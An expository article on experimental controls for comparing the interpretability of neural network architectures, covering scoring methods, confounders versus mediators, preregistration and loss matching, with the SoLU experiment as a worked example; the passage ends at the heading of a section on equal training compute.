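# Experimental controls for comparing interpretability across neural architectures

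## What is compared, and what can distort the comparison

Interpretability research studies what the parts of a neural network respond to and how they combine to produce an output. Some network designs look easier to understand than others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one formula inside a language model and found more neurons with an apparent meaning. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a network's connections to zero and found that far fewer parts were enough to carry out a simple task. But the more readable network may also be weaker, have had more training, or have more parts for researchers to choose from. Any of these differences could raise the score researchers use to judge readability, even if the design itself had no effect.

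An *interpretability score* is any number that measures how understandable a network's parts are. The comparison is meant to estimate how much this score would change if only the architecture changed. An *artifact* is a difference in the score caused by something other than the architectural property being tested.

### Networks, neurons and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the results, applies a simple formula called the activation function to each sum, and passes the outputs to the next layer. A *neuron* is one of these outputs, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. The *architecture* is the design chosen before training, including the number and width of the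 layers, the activation function, how many weights must stay at zero, and whether a router sends each input through only a few of the network's blocks (*experts*).

A language model is trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, by adjusting its weights to make the correct token more probable. The *training loss* measures the remaining error, usually as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30, so lower is better. To compare models, researchers normally use the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and neuron 12 in one has no particular relation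 to neuron 12 in the other.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to one. Elhage and colleagues mention a neuron that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features (recognizable properties of the input) than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has a single dimension and must record two rare features, French text and computer code. If French pushes the value up and code pushes it down, anyone reading the value goes wrong only when both occur at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this case, as the two features become rarer, a decoder with a cutoff at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder misses at least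 half of each feature's variance.

Polysemanticity and superposition do not always occur together, however. Shi and colleagues point out that features that do not overlap still produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are not aligned with the neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. A new architecture might therefore align the features with the neurons but leave just as many of them overlapping elsewhere. This would raise a score based on single neurons but might not change one based on directions in the whole layer.

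The usual tool for finding such directions is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the nonzero entries. In the main experiments of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the longer list had 64 times as many entries, with 32 nonzero at a time. At that ratio, a layer with 512 activations yields 32,768 entries. Each entry, or learned feature, is a *unit*, the general word for whatever is being interpreted, whether a neuron, a learned feature, a single weight or an expert. An SAE has its own design, settings and seed, so a score for its features depends on both networks. In many settings, Heap and colleagues got similar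 scores from SAEs trained on networks with random weights and SAEs trained on networks with learned weights.

### Four kinds of score

The oldest method is to ask people. Elhage and colleagues showed raters about 20 text snippets for each neuron, with the tokens on which it fired highlighted. Raters had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from each model, in shuffled order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. A model's score is the percentage of its neurons that pass, and with 60 neurons, a score of 50% has a sampling uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. A worse problem is that the snippets cover only a neuron's strongest firings, so raters can't see what it does when it fires weakly. In a note added after publication,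 Elhage and colleagues called the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" of this kind.

*Automated interpretability scores* replace the raters with language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline in which an explainer model receives passages on which a unit fires and writes a description. One feature fired on phrases like "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "will return", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer model then uses the description on new passages. In the *detection* task, it must pick out the passages on which the unit fires. In the *fuzzing* task, some tokens are marked, and the scorer must judge whether they are the ones on which the unit fires. A description that names the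 right tokens but misses the context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection. In *simulation*, an older task that takes more compute, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

Researchers often summarize detection and fuzzing by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scorer rates two firing passages 0.9 and 0.4 and two silent ones 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

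A *k-sparse probe* starts from the concept instead of the unit. It is a linear classifier that must detect a concept from only *k* neurons, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such probes on more than 100 concepts. With *k* = 1 they found a neuron that fires on the word "return" only when it stands in code written in the language Go. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it catches):

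F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 French passages and the probe flags 90 passages, 72 of them French, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.76. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, read a high F1 at *k* = 1 as a sign that the network has a monosemantic neuron for the concept, but the probe's score can't establish that. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that picked out compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly in the probe's own data but fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider range of text.

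*Circuit size* is the number of connections in a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts that is enough to reproduce one behavior after *ablation* of the rest (replacing each remaining part's activation with zero or with its average). Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss on a task, then count its edges, the nonzero weights that link its parts. One of their smallest worked examples is a circuit of twelve nodes and nine edges that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string of Python code. One neuron detects that there was an opening quote, another identifies its type, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) carries the type forward to the end of the string. Fewer edges mean less to understand, but Gao and colleagues call size only a proxy, and each circuit they interpreted by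 hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

### What else changes with the architecture

A comparison of architectures treats the architecture as a cause and the interpretability score as its effect. A researcher might want to know whether a new activation function raises the score by making each neuron stand for one thing. But the new design can also change the score in other ways. It may predict less accurately, need more arithmetic per token, contain more units, or have a lower *activation density*, the fraction of inputs on which a unit is active. Even before training, its random weights may impose a different structure on the data. Elhage and colleagues mention an extreme case in passing, replacing a network with a linear regression, which would be very easy to interpret but probably very bad at the task.

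The test itself can favor one architecture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) re-examined a task in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it. In earlier work, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, and 80% on ViT-B/32, a transformer. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably because participants could work out what the unit does not respond to and eliminate an option. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and between 26 and 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Subtraction is a rough correction,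 since people who understand a unit rely less on elimination. Still, ResNet-50's original three-point lead is weak evidence that it is more interpretable, because elimination alone adds about six points more to its score than to ViT-B/32's.

Only some differences between two models distort the comparison, and causal inference separates these *confounders* from *mediators*. A confounder affects the score and differs between the models for some reason other than the architecture. If a team trains its new design on cleaner text than the old one, the text is a confounder, and giving both models the same text removes a distortion. A mediator is something the architecture changes that in turn affects the score. If a design improves the score because its units fire less often, then rare firing is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes a real effect. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal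 inference* (2018) gives a similar example from social science, in which studies of education and happiness adjust for income and occupation, even though education may affect happiness partly through them.

*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) has a worked example that applies directly to comparing architectures. A cause raises an outcome by 0.35 directly. It also raises a mediator by 0.2, and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 0.65, which adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but an analysis that holds the mediator fixed gives only 0.35. If the cause is an architecture and the mediator is rare firing, holding rare firing fixed would leave out more than a quarter of a genuine improvement.

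In symbols, write *S* for the score, *A* for the architecture and *L* for the loss, and let do(·) mean that the experimenter sets a variable. The total effect of the architecture is

E[*S* | do(*A* = new)] − E[*S* | do(*A* = old)]

and the effect at a fixed loss ℓ is

E[*S* | do(*A* = new, *L* = ℓ)] − E[*S* | do(*A* = old, *L* = ℓ)]

Loss and activation density both come after the choice of architecture, so a comparison that equalizes them estimates a *controlled direct effect* of architecture. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) treats this as a legitimate quantity to estimate, as long as nobody mistakes it for the total effect. Someone deciding which network to build on a given budget may care more about the total effect.

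Matching on a mediator can also introduce bias. If the new design reaches the old one's loss only in carefully tuned runs, and careful tuning also affects the score, then a comparison at equal loss sets tuned models against untuned ones and can show a direct effect where there is none. *Not always towards the null* explains that adjusting for a mediator does not always shrink an effect towards zero, so a gap that remains after matching is not necessarily a conservative estimate.

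Activation density is difficult to control for because it can both contribute to interpretability and distort its measurement. An architecture may keep features separate by making units fire rarely. Rare firing may also make a unit easier to describe in one sentence, or change the difficulty of the scorer's task, without improving understanding. Matching density across architectures removes both effects, so it makes sense to report scores with and without matching.

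| Artifact | How it can move the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Simpler computations may be easier to name | *Loss-matched* models, with the same held-out prediction error |
| More training | Units may become clearer or more tangled as training goes on | *Compute-matched* models, trained with the same number of arithmetic operations |
| More capacity | More units give a search more chances to find a good one | Equal parameters, units and probe budgets |
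| Rarer activations | Rare firing can make description or scoring easier | Equal activation density |
| Uneven circuit search | A search that suits one design finds smaller circuits there | Same task loss, ablation method and search effort |
| Structure before training | The inputs and the wiring can produce a score without learning | *Randomly initialized control*: same architecture, untrained or re-randomized weights |
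| Fitting arbitrary labels | A flexible network or probe can succeed without a real concept | *Shuffled-label control*: labels with no link to the inputs |
| Lucky run | One set of starting weights may happen to score well | Several seeds for each architecture |

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Each added control gives researchers more decisions to make, and so more chances to choose a favorable result. Four scores and three ways of matching the models allow twelve comparisons. If architecture made no difference and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Comparisons on the same models are not independent, so the actual chance would differ, but there would still be a clear risk of a false positive.

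The scoring pipeline can itself distort a comparison. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanations, and compared the resulting variation with the effect of switching between three SAE designs. For simulation scores on the small language model Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. Two of the designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by 0.01 on fuzzing, so an author could report a gap or no gap by choosing the metric after seeing the results. The experiment held the underlying network constant, so it does not show how much the network's own architecture matters.

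The standard remedy is *preregistration*. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* defines it as specifying the design and analysis, posting the plan where others can find it before observing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. The practice comes from clinical trials and psychology. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces its arrival in machine learning to a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, where reviewers judged protocols before results existed, and to a lighter template by Hofman and colleagues in 2023, in which researchers fix the question, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set.

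*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, which is when some researchers see little point in it. Its reason is that expense used to discourage people from trying one specification after another, and cheap experiments remove that restraint. This applies well to interpretability, where training a large network is expensive but scoring it again with another metric is not. The plan doesn't have to revolve around significance tests. Researchers can register the quantity to estimate, the metric and a decision threshold, and can still report unexpected findings if they label them as unexpected.

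A plan for comparing architectures needs to state the predicted direction of the difference and the smallest difference that would matter. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) specified both in advance in its study of a geometric property of SAE features in Google's Gemma model. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and success could not be redefined because the decision rule was already frozen. The plan needs to describe the metric in as much detail as the prediction. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus, how examples were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. All of these except the stability result can go into the plan.

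The comparison also depends on the rule for matching models by size, which is easy to leave vague. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the networks that Herbst and colleagues studied, has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any token. A fair comparison would use a conventional network of 1 billion parameters if the rule is to match active parameters, or 7 billion if it is to match total parameters. Herbst and colleagues matched most of their models on active parameters and added a comparison with a conventional 7-billion-parameter network to address total size. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) handles a similar choice among SAEs by varying one property at a time, comparing architectures only at matched levels of sparsity.

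A plan should also provide for comparisons that go wrong. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, includes a ledger that marks every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. The study also reserved three seeds for replication before training any model on them. An architecture comparison would likewise be unscoreable if one of the models never reached the loss at which the plan called for comparing them.

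## Comparing models at equal loss

A weak model may seem more interpretable because it has learned only simple patterns, which are easy to name. Comparing models at the same held-out loss keeps researchers from mistaking this for an effect of the architecture. The control matters more when a model's strength and its interpretability score are closely linked.

### Whether weaker models score higher

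Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They drew 767 units at random, and about 30 people judged each one. Participants used example images to pick which of two new images activates the unit. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants scored around 80% on all nine. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help.

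This flat result may be partly due to an easy test. When the examples were synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, participants' scores did fall as the models' accuracy rose. With real photographs, the two new images came from the extremes of a unit's activations. When the researchers drew them from slightly less extreme levels, scores dropped sharply on both of the models they retested. Nine models are also too few to reveal a moderate trend, since a correlation among nine must exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

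Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got around the numbers problem by replacing the participants with a program. It does the same task by comparing images. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new image *q* and a set of examples *E*, according to a similarity model tuned to human judgments. Write *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating examples, *q*⁺ for the right choice and *q*⁻ for the wrong one. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

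*p* = σ(α · {[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]})

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices. The scores correlate at 0.98 with the human ones across models and at 0.80 across units, where noise in the human data would cap the correlation at about 0.82. The program also made correct predictions about units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks it picked out the 42 it scored highest and the 42 it scored lowest, and 236 new participants found the first group much easier than the second.

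Because they didn't have to pay participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between models. Much of that variation comes from a subset of units that score close to chance, not from a shift across all units.

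The 835 models differ in training data and design, so the correlation can't show that higher accuracy itself lowers the score. Comparing versions of one model from a single training run removes those differences. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and scored it after each one. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, higher than that of any of the 835 finished models, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy increased. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network first learns detectors for colors and simple shapes, which already help a little (a lot of blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with complex detectors that people find harder to understand.

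The automated score has a weakness, though, which becomes visible when the terms in the formula change places. The expression in braces equals

[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)] + [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)]

and the second bracket involves only the weakly activating examples. The program can therefore gain by elimination, just as Colin and colleagues found that people do. If elimination happens to be easier in weaker models, part of the downward trend has nothing to do with understanding units.

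Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants cannot answer by eliminating options. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, showed participants what activates a feature, and asked them to click where it would activate in a new photograph. Two of the models were supervised, trained on labeled images, and the other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for general use. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50 out of 100. ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size as the foundation models, scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. In a second test, participants described features in words, and the foundation models again scored below ViT-B.

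The foundation models are also the more accurate classifiers, so their scores could reflect the same trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Colin and colleagues argue that they don't, because the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and clicking scores was not significant (−0.48, *p* = 0.33). They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation across the 835 models was almost the same, and with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. On image segmentation, the correlation with the quality of participants' descriptions was −0.77, which was also not significant. On a third benchmark, which tests whether a model can identify which regions belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero.

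CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 have similar ImageNet accuracy, yet CLIP scored about 8 points higher, which is a better argument against a simple trade-off. All three are transformers of similar size, so the difference presumably comes from how they were trained, and matching two models on accuracy would not have removed it.

How interpretability changes with scale in language models depends on the method. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the explanation scores in that study "plummet" as the explained model gets larger. But GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, so some of the drop could reflect GPT-4's limits. When Elhage and colleagues had people rate neurons in conventional models, about a third seemed interpretable at every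 size, from a small one-layer model to one with 50 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models trained to use human-understandable concepts improved on all four interpretability metrics as training compute increased.

The evidence shows that stronger models don't always lose the same amount of interpretability, so a researcher can't correct for strength with a formula. The models being compared have to be equally strong.

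### Three ways to match loss

Losses are comparable only if both models predict the same held-out text, divided into the same tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict and raise the loss per token. To control for loss, a researcher can then weaken the stronger model, build a smaller one, or compare many models of each design.

The option that takes the least compute is to use an earlier version of the stronger model. Researchers usually save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training, and one of these will have about the same loss as the weaker model. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay about how precise an interpretation of a network should be, gives a general version of the method, in which researchers measure the loss of each model in a family ordered by complexity, then run the interpretability experiment on the one with the chosen loss.

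Matching loss with an early checkpoint means the two models differ in how far their training has gone. ResNet-50 scored higher after one epoch than at any later point, so an early checkpoint could beat a finished model of another design only because it is early. *Dmitry's Koan* adds that networks often learn narrow behaviors first and general ones later, whereas a good weakened copy of the final model would keep the general behaviors and lose the narrow ones.

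For some architectures, an early checkpoint does not yet have the intended design. Gao and colleagues start training with a dense network (one with no weights forced to zero) and gradually force more weights to zero, so an early checkpoint of their sparse model is not yet sparse.

The essay proposes "natural degradation" as an alternative. This method starts from the finished weights and alternates between adding random noise and taking steps that lower the loss, until it reaches a nearby network with the target loss. The noise is meant to wipe out detailed memorization, which takes up a lot of information but does little to lower the loss, and to leave the general mechanisms intact. The method takes more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it. The essay suggests experiments but does not report any. Noise could also be a confounder if it damages the structure of one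 architecture more than the other's. In a weight-sparse network, a researcher would have to add the noise only to the nonzero weights, since changing the zeros would destroy the sparsity under test.

Another way to match loss is to fully train a smaller version of the stronger architecture. Both models are then fully trained, but they differ in size, which can raise or lower an interpretability score. Zimmermann and colleagues found in their 835 models that the wider layers of a network tended to have more interpretable units, which would put a narrower baseline at a disadvantage. In OpenAI's results for language models, however, smaller models were easier to explain.

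Matching loss by choosing a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint may also leave that model weaker in ways the loss does not measure. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger language models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Models kept improving on those tasks when training continued after their loss had leveled off.

The most informative method is to draw a curve for each architecture rather than compare a single matched pair. Gao and colleagues plot their models by pretraining loss and average circuit size. Forcing more weights to zero in a network of a given size raises the loss and shrinks the circuits, so the models trace out a *capability-interpretability frontier*, the smallest average circuit size available at each loss. Readers can compare two architectures at any loss that both curves cover and see whether the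 ranking changes. A single pair, such as the sparse and dense models behind the finding that sparse models have circuits roughly 16 times smaller, shows the gap at only one loss.

A frontier depends on which models go into it. Gao and colleagues found that widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits. One reason is that the same number of connections can go in more places. Choosing which *L*₀ of *N* possible weights are nonzero takes about *L*₀ log *N* bits of information, so a larger *N* makes the model more expressive. It also leaves fewer connections per neuron. Barez and colleagues interpret this result to mean that a larger sparse model can have smaller circuits than a smaller one at the same performance, or better performance at the same interpretability. A team that allows larger models for its preferred architecture will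 therefore get a better frontier. Training more models of that architecture will also improve its frontier, because a frontier keeps only the best results, and the best of forty attempts is usually better than the best of ten.

Fitted curves make comparisons depend less on single lucky runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* fits curves to both loss and interpretability across three orders of magnitude of compute, for two kinds of language model and their interpretable counterparts. Extrapolating the loss curve to a model with 8 billion parameters predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats (a nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms). That is impressive for a forecast but too imprecise for matching models by loss, since researchers have built pairs whose losses differ by only about a tenth as much.

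### The SoLU experiment

Elhage and colleagues built such pairs in 2022, in an experiment that is still a useful model for loss matching. Their idea was to change the activation function so that each neuron would have a reason to stand for one feature. Conventional language models often use GeLU, which is approximately

GeLU(*x*) ≈ *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*)

and acts on every neuron separately. The *softmax linear unit* (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

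SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

Because the neurons compete for a share of that total, large values suppress small ones. In round numbers, Elhage and colleagues give these examples for a layer of four neurons:

| Input | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | Large values suppress small ones |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | A feature on one neuron survives |
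| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | A feature spread over four neurons shrinks |

The inputs in the last two rows differ in overall strength, but that doesn't explain the difference in the results. The vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, so they are equally strong inputs, but SoLU cuts the first to (½, ½, ½, ½), a quarter of its original length. A network can therefore send a stronger signal to later layers by putting it on a single neuron.

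Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as conventional models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which brought the loss back down. A LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation.

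*Softmax Linear Units* converts differences in loss into an equivalent model size to show how fully SoLU models recovered the performance of conventional ones. The researchers trained conventional models of several sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and used them to estimate the loss at any size in between. For each SoLU model, they estimated how large a conventional model would need to be to reach the same loss, then divided that size by the SoLU model's real size to get a multiplier. In the paper's example, if conventional models with 1 and 2 billion parameters have losses of 2.3 and 2.1, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 has a multiplier of 2.

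The actual multipliers all fell between 0.95 and 1.05, and the multiplier at 50 billion parameters was 1.01. In most cases the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of totals between 1.6 and 3. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats higher gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average. If a 5% difference in size corresponds to 0.01 nats, then a model that performs as if it were 30 to 50% smaller has a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. This estimate is rough because the loss difference that corresponds to 5% in size changes with model size, but it shows how large a gap the LayerNorm had to close.

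Converting a difference in loss into a difference in parameter count makes it easier to judge. When a large increase in size reduces loss only slightly, a gap in loss that looks negligible can correspond to a large difference in parameters. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged SoLU, because both models used settings, such as learning rates, that earlier work had chosen for conventional models and nobody had tuned for SoLU.

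With the losses matched, Elhage and colleagues compared neurons in models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Raters judged 60 neurons from each model by the quick, blind procedure described earlier. From 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons seemed interpretable in the conventional models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The gap was smaller at 64 layers, with 33% for the conventional model and 42% for the SoLU model.

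Nobody knows why the benefit shrank. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in a very large model may represent sophisticated concepts that a rater can't recognize in a minute or two. If so, SoLU's neurons might still be interpretable, but no longer at a glance. Alternatively, SoLU itself may work less well in very deep networks. Matching the losses doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it makes the two 64-layer models equally strong but leaves both much stronger than the 40-layer pair.

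The measured benefit also varied by rater. One rater marked about 20% of the conventional neurons as interpretable and the other two marked about 40%, while all three marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The stricter rater was less willing to overlook small activations. All three raters co-wrote the paper, so it was important that they didn't know which model each neuron came from.

### What the LayerNorm changed

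SoLU models had a new activation function and an extra LayerNorm that conventional models lacked. To separate the two effects, Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU and rated 60 of its neurons for interpretability. The model scored about halfway between the conventional model and the full SoLU model. The LayerNorm alone may therefore account for about half of the improvement at that size, but the split is uncertain because they rated so few neurons.

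The remaining combination, SoLU without the LayerNorm, would have completed the set, but those models had a higher loss, so any difference in their ratings would have mixed the effect of SoLU with the effect of weaker performance. The effect of weaker performance was probably small. The ratings of conventional models hardly changed over a range of losses more than a nat wide, so a gap of about a tenth of a nat is unlikely to have produced an improvement of 25 percentage points. Matching the loss mainly established that more neurons could look interpretable without making the model perform worse.

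Elhage and colleagues themselves doubted that this was the whole story. LayerNorm gives the same output if every number in its input is ten times larger or ten times smaller. When SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can simply enlarge it again. In fact, the softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels that division completely:

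LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

The later layers therefore receive exactly the same input as they would from a simple exponential activation function with no division. But the raters looked at activations from before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out features were still small.

This suggests that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. Some sit on single neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and matter only when no single-neuron feature is active and LayerNorm scales them up. If so, superposition would persist in small activations, which the raters never saw.

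To test the two-tier account, the researchers looked at examples from the whole range of a neuron's activations, before and after the LayerNorm. The neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After the LayerNorm, unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations, as the account predicts. He did not sort the examples blind, and he examined only one neuron this way, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. The changes in loss also fit the account, since performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when LayerNorm let the network use it again.

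If the account is right, the models reached equal loss partly by moving superposition to a place where the interpretability score couldn't detect it. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand features they had made no progress on before, particularly in the first layer. But they worried that the hidden features were harder to study than those of a conventional model, and that someone who looked only at SoLU activations might wrongly believe they had found everything. A component added to restore the loss therefore needs the same scrutiny as the architecture itself, including interpretability scores measured at both its input and its output.

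Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used *stitching* to find another difference between SoLU and GeLU models. They connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained linear map, then measured the loss of the combined model. Connecting early SoLU layers to later GeLU layers raised the loss more than the reverse. The GeLU layers seem to carry useful information that the SoLU layers lack, and Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's effective capacity.

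Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself, because difficulty in fitting the linear map could have produced the same asymmetry. SoLU was easier to stitch to itself, which makes that explanation less likely. The models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, and the asymmetry may not hold at larger sizes. Still, the researchers point out that ordinary performance tests don't easily reveal a difference like this one.

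### Different skills behind the same loss

Two models can have nearly the same average loss and still differ a lot on a small part of the text. Suppose that 5% of the tokens are code and that one model's loss on code is 0.2 nats higher than the other's. This raises its average loss by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 nats, which is within the range that Elhage and colleagues accepted as a match. Their own models show some sign of such differences. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and conventional models at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, although most other tests showed no consistent difference.

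*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) compares a language model designed to predict concepts with the conventional OLMo-3-7B. The new model had a lower training loss and scored 2.45 points higher on average across benchmarks. But the report notes that fitting the overall mixture of training text more closely can weaken a model in areas that make up little of that text, such as code. If a researcher compared the two models' interpretability on Python, the model with the lower average loss would be the weaker one at that task.

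Models that perform equally well can even do the same task in different ways. Brown and colleagues re-examined 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On sentences designed to expose shortcuts, some did fairly well because they had learned to use syntax, while others failed badly because they mostly checked whether the two sentences shared words. Word overlap is presumably easier to explain than syntax, so the worse copies might well have received better interpretability scores. Stitching showed that the two groups were nearly interchangeable in the early layers and diverged in the later ones.

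Researchers disagree about how often average loss misleads in this way. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) offers the best case for trusting it. It found that models trained to a similar loss on the same data also tend to have similar losses on many other tasks, even when their architectures differ as much as those of Mamba and transformers such as Llama and GPT. This suggests that matching models on loss is a good approximate control when they share training data.

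A model with lower loss can still perform worse on later tasks or after fine-tuning. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a shallow, wide model had a clearly lower training loss than a deep, narrow one after the same 250 billion tokens, yet did slightly worse on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared three versions of OLMo-2-1B that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. The version with the strongest decay had a higher loss than the one with the weakest (2.71 against 2.61), but performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. That gap of 0.1 nats is about ten times the typical difference between SoLU models and their partners.

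These exceptions concern depth and training settings, while an architecture built for interpretability makes a more fundamental change to how a network stores information. *LLMs on the Line* leaves open whether some designs could fit the training data well and still perform differently on other data. Until someone has tested this for sparse networks or networks with special activation functions, it is safer to match the loss both on the whole corpus and on the text used for the interpretability score. For a score based on neurons that respond to Python, that means matching the loss on Python separately.

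## Comparing models at equal training compute

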